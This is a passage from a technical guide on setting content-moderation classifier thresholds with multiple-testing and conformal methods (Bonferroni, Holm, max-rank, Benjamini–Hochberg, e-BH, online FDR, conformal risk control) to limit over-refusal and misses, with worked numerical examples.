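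To measure over-refusal, the operator should count flags on benign calibration items at the thresholds it plans to deploy. Suppose the hate and violence categories each wrongly flag 100 of 10,000 benign items, and 55 items get both flags. Together the two categories block 145 items. If the flags were independent, about one item would get both. The correlation between the flags is (0.0055 − 0.0001)/0.0099, or about 0.55. If the operator selected the items partly by score, it has to weight these counts the same way as the error rates.

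When two categories have different false-positive rates, the correlation between their false flags can be low even if the rarer category's false flags all coincide with the other's. For example, if the hate classifier wrongly flags 1% of benign items, the self-harm classifier wrongly flags 0.1%, and every benign item flagged for self-harm is also flagged for hate, the correlation is only 0.31. A clearer measure is the share of the rarer category's false flags that coincide with the other's, which here is 100%. The operator should also count the benign items that each category alone flags, because raising one category's threshold unblocks only items that no other category flags.

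Ten categories allow 1,024 combinations of flags, too many to estimate the frequency of each. Tyagi and Guo (2024) also point out in *Multi-label Classification under Uncertainty* that not all combinations of labels appear in the data. But the operator can directly count the items with at least one flag, and counting how often each of the 45 pairs of categories is flagged together is usually enough to find the main clusters.

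To measure how often two categories miss the same items, the operator should compare them only on items that belong to both. Among all violating items, an item that isn't hateful must contain some other harm, which makes the categories look negatively correlated. If half the items are only hateful and half only violent, even a perfect classifier's two flags have a correlation of −1. But items that belong to both categories may be scarce. With 60 of them and an 80% catch rate in each category, the system would miss about 2 if the categories fail independently and 12 if they always fail on the same items. A sample of this size is usually enough to distinguish these two extremes, but it gives only a rough estimate of anything in between.

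## Limiting the chance of any false flag on a benign item

An operator with ten categories and a 1% limit on over-refusal has to set the thresholds so that at most 1% of benign items are flagged in one or more categories. Statisticians have the same problem when they test many hypotheses on one data set, because every extra test is another chance of a false positive. Their corrections also work for moderation if the operator treats each flag as a positive test result.

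### Flags as hypothesis tests

For an item x, let the null hypothesis H_k be that x does not belong to category k. We reject H_k only if the evidence against it is strong. Flagging category k means rejecting H_k, and a false flag is a false rejection. On a benign item all ten null hypotheses are true, so the family-wise error rate is the over-refusal rate.

The "family" here is the ten categories of one item. Statisticians also use the term for other sets of tests. For example, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) applies it to several new items at once. If the family were a day's 990,000 benign messages, a 1% limit on the chance of any false flag would allow almost no flags.

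*Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) distinguishes weak control, which limits the family-wise error rate only when every null hypothesis is true, from strong control, which limits it no matter how many are false. An over-refusal budget needs only weak control. Strong control matters if an operator also wants to avoid false flags on violating items, such as a self-harm flag on an insult.

The evidence against H_k is a p-value. With n benign calibration items, the conformal p-value is

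p_k(x) = (1 + number of calibration items scoring at or above s_k(x) in category k) / (n + 1).

If 49 of 9,999 benign items score at least as high as x for hate, the p-value for hate is 50/10,000, or 0.5%, so roughly one benign item in 200 scores this high. The p-value isn't the probability that x is benign, which also depends on how common hate is.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) study this formula in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, where they use it to spot unusual cases when the calibration data contain only normal ones. The formula works because a new benign item is exchangeable with the n calibration items, so when all n + 1 items are sorted by score, the new one is equally likely to land in any place. Its p-value is 1% or less only if it lands in the top 1% of places, and the chance of that is at most 1%. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities.

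The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a category that may flag only 0.1% of benign items needs at least 999 benign items to be able to flag anything.

The guarantee is also an average over all possible calibration sets. Bates and colleagues warn that an operator has only one set, which may be unlucky. With 999 benign items and a 1% limit on one category, the true false-flag rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution, a case of a general result given by Angelopoulos and colleagues. The rate is above 1% for about 46% of calibration sets and between roughly 0.5% and 1.6% for 90% of them. With 9,999 items, that 90% range narrows to between 0.84% and 1.17%. An operator who has only 999 items and wants to be 95% sure of staying within 1% can flag only scores above the 995th smallest benign score, instead of the 990th.

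### Bonferroni, Šidák and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the budget α equally among the K categories and flags category k if p_k ≤ α/K. With a 1% budget and ten categories, each category may flag up to 0.1% of benign items. The over-refusal rate can't exceed the sum of the categories' rates, so it stays at or below 1%.

The shares don't have to be equal, as long as they add up to α and the operator fixes them before looking at the calibration scores. A larger share for severe categories lowers their thresholds and reduces their misses. The tiers that the invented service set for itself already add up to 1%. With 9,999 benign calibration items they become:

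| Tier | Categories | Tier's share | Limit per category | Calibration items that may score above each cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2 | 0.3% | 0.15% | 14 |
| Serious | 4 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 9 |
| Lesser | 4 | 0.3% | 0.075% | 6 |

Bonferroni needs no assumption about how the categories' scores are related. Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2025), in *Max-Rank*, remark in passing that Bonferroni and Holm "presume independence", but their proof for Bonferroni uses only the sum of the separate rates, which is an upper bound on the chance of any false flag under any dependence. Hemerik proves both methods the same way. Dependence affects how much of the allowed false-flag rate goes unused. With ten categories at 0.1% each, the system blocks 0.996% of benign items if the false flags are independent and 0.1% if they always coincide.

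Šidák's correction does assume independence. It sets each category's limit at

a = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/K),

which for ten categories and a 1% budget is 0.1005% instead of 0.1%. Hemerik notes that it can fail when p-values are negatively correlated. A classifier that makes a single choice among categories is such a case: if its flags never overlap, ten categories at 0.1005% block 1.005% of benign items. Neither the gain nor the risk is worth much thought here. With 9,999 benign items, Šidák and Bonferroni give exactly the same thresholds.

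Holm's method starts like Bonferroni but relaxes the limit after each flag. The operator sorts the item's p-values and compares the smallest with α/K, the next with α/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. Suppose a call to attack worshippers has p-values of 0.02% for violence, 0.11% for hate and more than 1% for everything else. Bonferroni flags only violence, because 0.11% is above its limit of 0.1%. Holm flags violence and then compares hate with 1%/9, or 0.111%, so it flags hate too.

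Holm's procedure flags an item in at least one category exactly when Bonferroni does, because their first steps are identical. It can only add more category flags to an item that is already flagged. Those extra flags don't help an operator who simply blocks every flagged item, but they can help an operator who sends hate and violence to different reviewers.

Like Bonferroni, Holm is valid under any dependence between the tests. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) derives this from the fact that Holm amounts to running a Bonferroni test on every subset of the hypotheses. *Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees* (2026) relies on this property when it tests many settings of a language model on the same calibration prompts, which makes the results strongly dependent.

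In moderation, however, Holm's extra flags appear only on items that already have one, and ideally most of those items are violating. P-values computed from benign calibration items are valid only for benign items. For example, a threat that isn't hateful will often score higher for hate than ordinary messages do, because threats and hate share a vocabulary, so its p-value for hate will be too small too often. Strong control would need calibration items for hate that include other kinds of violation, in the proportions found in live traffic.

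### Using the overlap between categories

Bonferroni limits are set for the worst case, in which no two false flags fall on the same item. If half of each category's false flags instead come from one trigger common to all categories, as in the earlier model for combining thresholds, limits of 0.1% per category block only 0.55% of benign items. Each category could then flag about 0.18% of benign items while keeping the total blocked within 1%.

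In 1993, Westfall and Young published a way to estimate this overlap from data. In Hemerik's account, the statistician reshuffles the data many times so that the null hypotheses hold, computes all the test statistics on each reshuffled version and keeps only the largest. The cutoff is a high quantile of these maxima. Because all the statistics in each round come from the same reshuffled data, tests that tend to give false alarms together still do so, which keeps the maxima lower than if the tests were independent. On a riboflavin production data set, Holm's method rejected 53 hypotheses and the maximum method rejected 74.

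A moderation team can take the highest of each benign calibration item's ten scores and set a shared cutoff at a quantile of those highest scores. It doesn't need to reshuffle anything, because all ten null hypotheses are already true for a benign item. The categories' scores may be on different scales, though, which is a problem for any shared cutoff.

Max-rank, the method of Timans and colleagues, replaces the scores with ranks. With 999 benign items and a 1% budget, the steps are:

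1. In each category, rank the benign items from 1 (lowest score) to 999 (highest).
2. For each item, keep its highest rank in any category.
3. Sort these 999 maxima and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈1,000 × 0.99⌉ = 990, counting from the smallest. Call its value r.
4. In each category, flag any new item that scores above the benign item with rank r.

A miniature version has nine benign items, three categories and a budget of 30%, which is absurdly loose but keeps the table short:

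| Item | Hate rank | Violence rank | Self-harm rank | Highest rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| F | 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| G | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| H | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| I | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The position is ⌈10 × 0.7⌉ = 7, and the seventh smallest maximum is 8. Each category therefore flags anything above its second-highest benign score. Bonferroni, with 10% per category, would flag only scores above the highest benign score. The thresholds differ because item A has the highest benign score for both hate and violence, so two false flags wrongly block only one item.

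With 999 items and ten categories, r is 990 if all the categories rank the items identically, and each category can then use the full 1%. If each category ranks a different item at the top, r is 999, and the thresholds are the same as Bonferroni's.

### Whether max-rank's guarantee is exact

With a limited number of calibration items, max-rank can slightly exceed the budget, although Timans and colleagues present it as fully valid for conformal prediction. The ranks and the cutoff come from the same calibration items, but the new item plays no part in the ranking, so it is no longer exchangeable with the others. Fan and Sesia (2025), in *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization*, make this objection to a closely related method, which uses means and standard deviations from the calibration data to put several errors on a common scale. They found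 that this method does well in large samples but has no guarantee in small ones.

The excess is easy to calculate for ten categories with independent scores, 999 benign items and a 1% budget. In about 96% of calibration sets, a different item has the top score in each category, so the cutoff rank r is 999 and the system blocks 0.996% of benign items on average. In the other 4%, one item has the top score in two or more categories by chance. The cutoff rank then falls to 998, and the average over-refusal rate roughly doubles to 1.98%. The overall average is 1.04%, which exceeds the budget by 0.04 percentage points.

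That excess is small, and an operator who wants an exact guarantee can remove it by splitting the benign items into two parts. The first part sets the rank scale, and the second provides the maxima and the cutoff. The standard conformal guarantee holds for any method of reducing an item's scores to one number, as long as the operator chooses the method without using the second part. The operator can therefore also give categories unequal shares by dividing each category's p-value by a weight chosen in advance and using the smallest result.

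The part that fixes the scale has to be large. If it has 999 items, about 1% of the benign items in the other part will outscore all of them in at least one of ten independent categories. Those items tie at the top of the scale. If the other part also has 999 items and ten or more of them tie, the cutoff equals the tied score and the system never flags anything. Using 9,999 items to fix the scale reduces the share that tie to about 0.1%. These items don't need labels, since the guarantee holds for any fixed scale, but violating items in unlabelled traffic would change how the budget divides between categories.

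Fan and Sesia dislike splitting the data because it leaves fewer items for setting the cutoff and makes the result less stable. Their method for avoiding it in numerical predictions is complicated because the true value for the new case is unknown. In moderation, the new item's scores are known, so a simpler method is exact. The system ranks the new item together with the 999 benign ones in each category, and blocks it if at most ten of the 1,000 items, itself included, have a highest rank at least as high as its own. The drawback is that the system has to redo the ranking for every message instead of using ten fixed thresholds.

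### How max-rank performed in experiments

Timans and colleagues simulated up to 20 tests with a 5% limit on the family-wise error rate. With 100,000 samples, max-rank's error rate stayed close to 5% at every level of correlation, while Bonferroni's fell towards zero as the correlation rose. Max-rank was less reliable with smaller samples. When the tests were uncorrelated, it needed roughly 100 samples per test, and with 1,000 samples and ten tests it slightly exceeded the limit. A 1% limit would probably require more samples, because the cutoff would depend on fewer items.

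They also tried the method on real data, predicting several numbers at once with an interval around each. A true value outside its interval is the equivalent of a false flag, and the allowed chance of at least one such error was 10%.

| Data | Numbers predicted | Error rate, no correction | Error rate, Bonferroni | Error rate, max-rank | Max-rank's intervals compared with Bonferroni's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
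| Website traffic | 3 | 17% | 5% | 9% | 31% narrower |
| River flow | 8 | 50% | 8% | 10% | 15% narrower |
| Product prices | 16 | 50% | 4% | 10% | 29% narrower |

In moderation, narrower intervals correspond to lower thresholds and so fewer misses. Taking the maximum of the raw errors, without ranking them, also roughly met the budget, but on the website data it gave intervals 15% wider than Bonferroni's, which is consistent with the method's sensitivity to differences in scale.

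None of these experiments involved a moderation classifier. In moderation, the gain over Bonferroni depends on how often the categories' false flags coincide, and Timans and colleagues expect no gain when the dependence is negative.

### Limiting the number of false flags

Fisch and colleagues set a looser target, a limit on how many false labels an item receives. Their method adds labels to an item one at a time, starting with the most probable, and a neural network estimates how many of the labels so far are false. The method keeps the largest set whose estimate is below a cutoff, and the calibration data determine the cutoff. To keep the expected number of false labels at or below k, the cutoff must satisfy

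(B + total false labels on the calibration items) / (n + 1) ≤ k,

where B is the largest number of labels an item can get. The added B allows for the worst that could happen on the new item.

For ten categories and a limit of 0.01 false flags per benign item, 9,999 benign items may have 90 false flags in total, and 999 items may have none. This limit also keeps over-refusal within 1%, but it is stricter than necessary for that purpose because a wrongly blocked item with three false flags counts three times. Fisch and colleagues also allow a limit on the chance of any false flag. If that limit is 1%, up to 99 of the 9,999 benign items may have false flags, however many each one has.

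Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that the labels of one item depend on each other in unknown ways, but their method doesn't need to model this dependence. It requires only that the items be exchangeable. Each calibration item contributes a single number, its count of false labels. If hate and violence are always falsely flagged together, the counts already reflect it. Max-rank with split data avoids modeling the dependence for the same reason.

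In the drug-screening test, the method found 36.1% of the suitable molecules with a limit of five expected false positives, compared with 29.8% for a list of fixed length. The neural network helped most when there were many possible labels, so a simpler score would probably do nearly as well with ten categories.

A target that allows even one false flag per benign item makes no sense under the any-flag rule, because the system could block every benign message and still meet it. Such a target can suit a team whose reviewers check each flag before anything happens to the item.

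### The cost in misses

All these methods set thresholds from benign items alone, so they put no limit on misses. A classifier that never flags anything has an over-refusal rate of zero but misses every harmful item. The more categories share the false-flag budget, the higher each threshold has to be, which adds the most misses where harmful and harmless items have similar scores.

Suppose that in one category the benign scores follow a bell curve, and that the violating scores follow the same curve shifted up by three standard deviations. With ten such categories and a 1% over-refusal budget, the share of violating items that their own category catches depends on how far the false flags overlap:

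| Basis for the thresholds | Benign items each category may flag | Violating items caught |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.1% | 46% |
| Measured overlap, half of false flags from a common trigger | 0.18% | 54% |
| Measured overlap, all false flags coincide | 1% | 75% |

Measuring the overlap helps, but even in the best case a quarter of violations score below their own category's threshold. Label errors can make this much worse. With 999 benign items, the Bonferroni correction places each category's threshold just above the highest benign score. One real threat mislabelled as benign could therefore raise the threshold for threats above the scores of most other threats, while the over-refusal rate would still look excellent.

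## Limiting the share of flags that are wrong

When harm is rare, most blocks can be mistakes even if an operator keeps over-refusal at 1%. If reviewers check every flag, or if each flag takes down someone's post, it may make more sense to limit the share of flags that are wrong. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) introduced the best-known method for this in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*. They argued that a false finding usually does less damage among many findings than on its own, so a limit on the chance of making even one error is often stricter than necessary.

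### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The procedure starts with m p-values and a level α, the highest acceptable false discovery rate.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with kα/m, a limit that rises with the rank.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is within its limit, and flag everything up to that rank.

Suppose one item has the ten category p-values below, and the level is 10%. The last column shows a more cautious variant, which divides the level by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, or 2.93 for ten tests. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) describes this variant.

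| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 5 to 10 | 0.20 or more | 0.010 | 0.017 to 0.10 | 0.050 to 0.10 | 0.017 to 0.034 |
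| Categories flagged | | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The rising limit comes from estimating the share of flags that are false. If the system flags every p-value up to t, ten tests produce at most 10t false flags on average. At t = 0.031, that is 0.31 false flags among four, or about 8%. Adding a fifth category with a p-value of 0.20 would raise the estimate to 2 in 5, or 40%. The procedure picks the cutoff that gives the most flags while keeping this estimate within the level.

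Holm's method stops at the first p-value that fails its limit, but Benjamini–Hochberg flags everything up to the largest p-value that passes. If the four smallest p-values were 0.015, 0.018, 0.022 and 0.031, the smallest would fail its limit, so Bonferroni and Holm would flag nothing. Benjamini–Hochberg would still flag all four.

In Benjamini and Hochberg's example, a trial compared two treatments for heart attacks on 15 outcomes. At a 5% level, the Bonferroni correction found three significant differences, and the new procedure found a fourth, lower mortality.

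### Which decisions to count together

How much protection the procedure gives depends heavily on which tests the operator includes. For a single benign message, the false discovery rate equals the over-refusal rate, so a 10% level permits 10% over-refusal. On the invented service, 10% over-refusal would mean 99,000 wrong blocks a day and at most 10,000 correct ones. About 91% of blocks could therefore be wrong even if the false discovery rate for each message stayed within 10%.

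Benjamini and Yekutieli note that limiting the rate separately in several sets of tests usually limits it overall too, but only if the sets are large and don't consist entirely of true null hypotheses. Moderation meets neither condition, because each message has only ten categories and all ten null hypotheses are true for 99% of messages.

Within an item, the procedure is therefore more useful for naming categories than for deciding whether to block. An operator could block with thresholds that limit over-refusal, then use Benjamini–Hochberg to decide which specialist reviewers see the item. A 10% limit can be restrictive even for this use. If an item has one true category, one wrong flag alongside the correct one makes half its flags wrong, so a 10% average allows this on only one such item in five. Fisch and colleagues warn that when true labels are few, limiting the false discovery rate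 can leave many items with no labels.

The procedure is much more useful across a batch of items. Each item gets one p-value for the null hypothesis that it is benign, which can be computed, for example, by comparing its highest category rank with those of benign calibration items. A 10% level then means that, on average, at most one in ten blocks in the batch is wrong. Review teams can plan around that figure, and platforms can use it to set a precision target for takedowns.

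A batch can still meet an overall limit when every flag in one category is wrong. If a batch has 900 correct fraud flags and 100 incorrect self-harm flags, only 10% of its flags are wrong. Running the procedure separately for each category prevents this, but a rare category then has to meet the limit on its own.

Mixing categories also lets a wave of obvious violations loosen the cutoff for all other messages. Suppose the invented service's benign and violating scores follow the same two bell curves, three standard deviations apart. On a normal day, a 10% level leads to about 400 wrong blocks. If someone posts 50,000 copies of an easily detected scam, the extra flags raise every later limit, and wrong blocks climb to about 5,900. The procedure still meets its target, because just under 10% of flags are wrong, but nearly fifteen times as many innocent users lose a message.

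### How the cutoff moves with the amount of harm

The scam wave is an extreme case of something that happens with any change in traffic. With the same bell curves and plenty of calibration data, the cutoff at a 10% level depends heavily on how common harm is:

| Share of messages violating | Cutoff on the p-value | Violating messages caught | Wrong blocks a day | Wrong share if the cutoff stays at 0.0004 |
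|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.008 | 72% | 7,100 | 1% |
| 1% | 0.0004 | 36% | 400 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.000012 | 11% | 12 | 53% |

When harm becomes rarer, Benjamini–Hochberg limits the share of flags that are wrong by catching a smaller fraction of the harm. A fixed threshold still catches 36% of the harm, but the share of its flags that are wrong rises from 10% to 53%. A threshold chosen on last month's traffic to meet a 10% limit may therefore no longer meet it.

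The same conversion works for published test results. Ovalle and colleagues' classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests at a cutoff where they allowed it to flag at most 5% of safe ones. If it flags exactly 5% of safe requests, then 6% of its flags are wrong when half of all requests are harmful, 36% when a tenth are, and 86% when one in a hundred is. For 10% of its flags to be wrong at that cutoff, about 36% of requests would have to be harmful.

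When little of the traffic is harmful, a classifier must catch violations at a very low false-flag rate, and summary measures can hide whether it does. In the same tests, a DeepSeek model had almost the same F1 score on requests as Ovalle and colleagues' classifier (88.5% against 88.8%) but caught only 46.6% of harmful requests at the 5% limit. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) reports a similar problem with AUROC. In its simulations, detectors with equal AUROC differed by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies they found under a limit on the false discovery rate.

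### When the p-values depend on each other

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent p-values. The p-values in a batch aren't independent if the operator compares every item with the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain unusually few high scores, all the new items get p-values that are too small.

Bates and colleagues calculated that the correlation between two benign items' p-values is 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration items. With 9,999 calibration items, the correlation is only 0.0001, but it can still make methods that add up evidence across a large batch unreliable. One such method is Fisher's combination test, which checks whether a batch contains any unusual items. It should give a false alarm 5% of the time, but it gives one 20.5% of the time when there are three times as many new items as calibration items and both numbers are large.

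Benjamini–Hochberg still works because the dependence is positive. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the procedure keeps its guarantee under a condition called positive regression dependence. Roughly, this means that a higher p-value for one benign item never makes the other p-values more likely to be low. Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values with a shared calibration set meet this condition if the benign items are independent of each other and of the calibration set. The false discovery rate is then at most α times the share of the batch that is benign.

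That proof doesn't cover the ten categories of one item, whose p-values tend to move in opposite directions if the classifier makes a single choice among them. Benjamini and Yekutieli cite a result that two negatively correlated normal test statistics push the error rate slightly above the chosen level. With ten tests, a 10% level could produce an error rate of 29% in the worst case, but they describe the distribution that does this as "quite bizarre". Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, points out that the procedure appears to work in practice for many distributions without positive dependence.

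The Benjamini–Yekutieli variant is safe under any dependence, but it is much stricter. It lowers a 10% level to 3.4% for ten categories, and would lower it to 0.7% for a batch of a million items, even though the shared calibration set doesn't require any correction.

E-values are another way to handle unknown dependence. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against it. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, proved that a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values, called e-BH, controls the false discovery rate under any dependence without a correction. It finds the largest k for which the k largest e-values are all at least m/(kα), and flags those k.

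The simplest e-value comes from a cutoff c that the operator fixes in advance. A category gets 1/c if its p-value is at most c, and 0 otherwise. A benign item passes with probability at most c, so the average is at most 1. For the item with ten p-values, the result depends on the choice of c:

| Cutoff fixed in advance | E-value of each category that passes | Categories that pass | E-value needed to flag them all | Categories flagged |
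|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 2 | 50 | 2 |
| 4% | 25 | 4 | 25 | 4 |
| 5% | 20 | 4 | 25 | 0 |

A lucky cutoff flags as many categories as Benjamini–Hochberg, but a slightly looser one flags none. An operator who fixed the cutoff at 4% would also miss any item with fewer than four suspicious categories, however extreme their scores. Better e-values avoid these jumps, but Lee and Ren (2024) say in *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* that e-BH is often too cautious in practice, with a false discovery rate far below the target and therefore more misses.

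Statisticians have recently found ways to recover some of this loss. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (2025) gives versions of e-BH and Benjamini–Yekutieli that never flag less than the originals and sometimes flag more. Goeman did the same for Benjamini–Hochberg. At a 10% level, Goeman's version raised the number of findings from 12 to 15 in a data set with 34 tests, and from 1,139 to 1,214 in one with 4,289. The improvement is largest when many null hypotheses are false, so it would probably be small for traffic that is 99% benign.

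Lee, Popov and Ren (2026), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, applied e-values to detecting malicious prompts. In each of 1,000 runs, their method searched 100 new prompts, 20 of them malicious, using 2,000 benign prompts for reference. It chose among twelve detectors separately for each new prompt. This makes the dependence between p-values so complicated that Benjamini–Hochberg loses its guarantee, but e-BH keeps it. A strengthened form of e-BH found about as many malicious prompts as Benjamini–Hochberg. Live traffic would be much harder because malicious prompts are rarer there than in this test, where they made up one in five.

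### How many benign items a batch needs

Rare harm also requires a very large calibration set. To flag k items in a batch of m, Benjamini–Hochberg needs k p-values at or below αk/m. With n benign calibration items the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so

n + 1 ≥ m / (αk).

Suppose 100 out of a million messages are violating, and the level is 10%. Flagging 100 messages requires p-values of at most 0.1 × 100 / 1,000,000, or 0.00001, which takes about 100,000 benign calibration items. If 10,000 of the messages were violating, 999 calibration items would be enough.

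Hennhöfer and Preisach work through a smaller case, with 1,000 calibration items, a batch of 1,000 and a 10% level. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so the procedure flags either no items or at least ten. If the batch contains ten anomalies and the detector separates them perfectly, the procedure finds all ten. If the batch contains only five, the procedure finds 3.1% of them on average, even with a perfect detector, because it can flag them only when enough normal items also happen to score higher than the whole calibration set.

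More calibration data removes this limit, but it can't make up for a weak classifier. With the bell curves used above and 100 violating messages in a million, the procedure would catch only about two of the 100, even with unlimited calibration data.

Collecting 100,000 benign items may take less work than it sounds. The operator can score 100,000 random messages and have annotators check only the highest-scoring ones for violations, because the smallest p-values depend only on those. If one message in 10,000 is a violation, the sample would contain about ten. If these stayed in the calibration set with high scores, most new violations would no longer get a p-value of 0.00001.

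Splitting the traffic into small batches reduces the calibration data needed, but it doesn't keep the overall share of wrong flags below 10%. In a batch of 1,000 messages, a single flag requires a p-value no higher than 0.0001, which takes about 10,000 calibration items. However, the 10% limit then applies to the share of wrong flags averaged over batches, and roughly nine in ten batches contain no violation. About a tenth of those will produce a false flag. Over all 1,000 batches, more than half of the flags would be wrong, even if the classifier caught every violating message.

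### Decisions that arrive one at a time

A chat service can't wait for the day's traffic before it decides whether to block a message. Online methods set a cutoff for each new p-value using only earlier decisions. Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, describe the common approach as a kind of spending account. Each test uses up some of an allowance, and each flag earns more. In the LORD++ method, the cutoffs α_1, α_2, … must always satisfy

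(α_1 + … + α_t) / max(1, number of flags so far) ≤ α.

The numerator of this fraction is an upper estimate of the number of false flags so far. At a 10% level, every flag after the first adds 0.1 to the sum of p-value cutoffs available for later messages. If the system flags one message in 10,000, that 0.1 is spread over 10,000 messages, so the average cutoff is 0.00001. Online decisions therefore need calibration sets about as large as those for a big batch. After a long period without flags, most of the available sum has been used, and the next violating message needs an even smaller p-value to be flagged.

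Lu and colleagues use later feedback to recover part of the allowance. When a reviewer confirms that a message really was violating, the cutoff used for it no longer counts towards the estimate of false flags. The method also works if reviewers see only flagged messages or if their answers arrive late. It did better than existing methods in simulations and on real data, but the gain should be small in ordinary traffic. If 1% of messages are violating, even perfect feedback would recover only about 1% of the allowance used.

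The standard online methods also assume that each benign message's p-value is independent of all the others, but using a shared calibration set violates this assumption. Lu and colleagues avoid this problem by updating the calibration set as messages arrive. Other researchers have developed online methods that use e-values and allow any dependence.

Social platforms have another option, because they can take down a post after first leaving it up. A platform that reran Benjamini–Hochberg on all posts so far might have to restore posts it had already removed, since the p-value cutoff can fall as benign posts accumulate. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which every flag is final but an unflagged item can still be flagged later. The method keeps the false discovery rate at or below the chosen level at every step.

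With all these methods, whether a message is blocked depends partly on what other people have posted. The same borderline joke might pass on a quiet morning and be blocked during a scam wave. This inconsistency is easier to defend when flagged messages go to human reviewers than when they are blocked automatically. Fixed thresholds are easier to explain for automatic blocks.

### Limiting the share in one particular batch

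A false discovery rate of 10% is an average over many possible batches and calibration sets, so the share of wrong flags in one batch can be much higher. Suppose the invented service calibrates on 9,999 benign items, flags messages at a p-value cutoff of 0.001, and catches 9,000 violating messages at that cutoff. The expected number of wrong flags is 990, or about 10% of all flags. But for one calibration set in twenty, the true false-flag rate is above 0.157% instead of 0.1%. The service then makes at least 1,550 wrong flags, about 15% of all flags, and the excess recurs daily until the operator recalibrates.

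No useful method can keep the share of flags that are wrong below 10% in every batch. Benjamini and Hochberg point out that if every null hypothesis is true, a single flag makes that share 100%. A method can, however, limit how often the share exceeds a stated bound. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that they are valid for, say, 90% of calibration sets. The drawback is that the smallest possible p-value rises, from about 0.001 to 0.0046 with 1,000 calibration items. By the same formula, the search for 100 violating messages in a million would need about 460,000 benign items instead of 100,000.

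*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) instead gives an upper bound on the wrong share at every possible cutoff. Under exchangeability, the p-values of benign items depend only on how the items rank against the calibration set, so the method can simulate them with random numbers, whatever the classifier. It uses many simulations to find a curve that the share of benign p-values below each cutoff rarely exceeds. Multiplying that curve by the batch size and dividing by the actual number of flags gives the bound. With 90% probability, for example, the true wrong share is below the bound at all cutoffs at once.

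A review team can therefore look at the whole curve before choosing a cutoff. With ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg, the team would have to fix the level in advance. If it tried 5%, found too few flags and switched to 10%, the guarantee would no longer hold.

Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, also let the user choose a set of flags afterwards. Their method uses e-values to produce a series of possible sets, each with an estimate of the share of its flags that are wrong. A team with time for 500 reviews could pick the set with the lowest estimate among those with at least 500 items. The method guarantees that the true share divided by the estimated share averages at most 1, however the team chooses.

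This guarantee is weaker than a bound that holds with 90% probability. A method that always estimated 10% would satisfy the guarantee even if every flag were wrong in one batch out of ten, provided the other nine had no errors. Zhu and Simeone also assume that the labelled calibration data and the new batch are exchangeable, including their labels. If harm suddenly became more or less common, that assumption would fail, but p-values based only on benign items would still be valid.

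## Conformal risk control with one error budget

Multiple-testing methods limit false flags but not misses. An operator who has to keep misses within a budget can instead set the thresholds using calibration items that violate policy. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this for a whole system at once, for any classifier and any score distribution.

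The method starts with a loss, a number that measures how badly the system did on one item. The simplest loss is 1 if the system misses a violating item and 0 if the system catches it. The operator also needs a single setting, λ, that controls how much the system flags by lowering the thresholds as λ increases. Raising λ must never increase an item's loss. The any-flag rule meets this requirement because lowering a threshold never removes a flag.

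Write L_i(λ) for the loss on calibration item i, B for the largest possible loss and α for the budget. The operator chooses the smallest λ for which

(L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new item is then at most α. With 1,000 violating items and a 5% miss budget, the system may miss up to 49 of them, since (49 + 1)/1,001 is 4.995%. A fiftieth miss would raise this to 5.09%. With 100 violating items it may miss four, and with 19 it cannot miss any. With 18, even zero misses gives 1/19, or 5.3%, so no threshold meets the budget and the method defaults to flagging everything. A 1% budget requires at least 99 violating items.

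*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the rule as ordinary tuning with a slightly stricter target. With 1,000 items and a 10% budget, the operator tunes to 9.91%.

### Why the rule works

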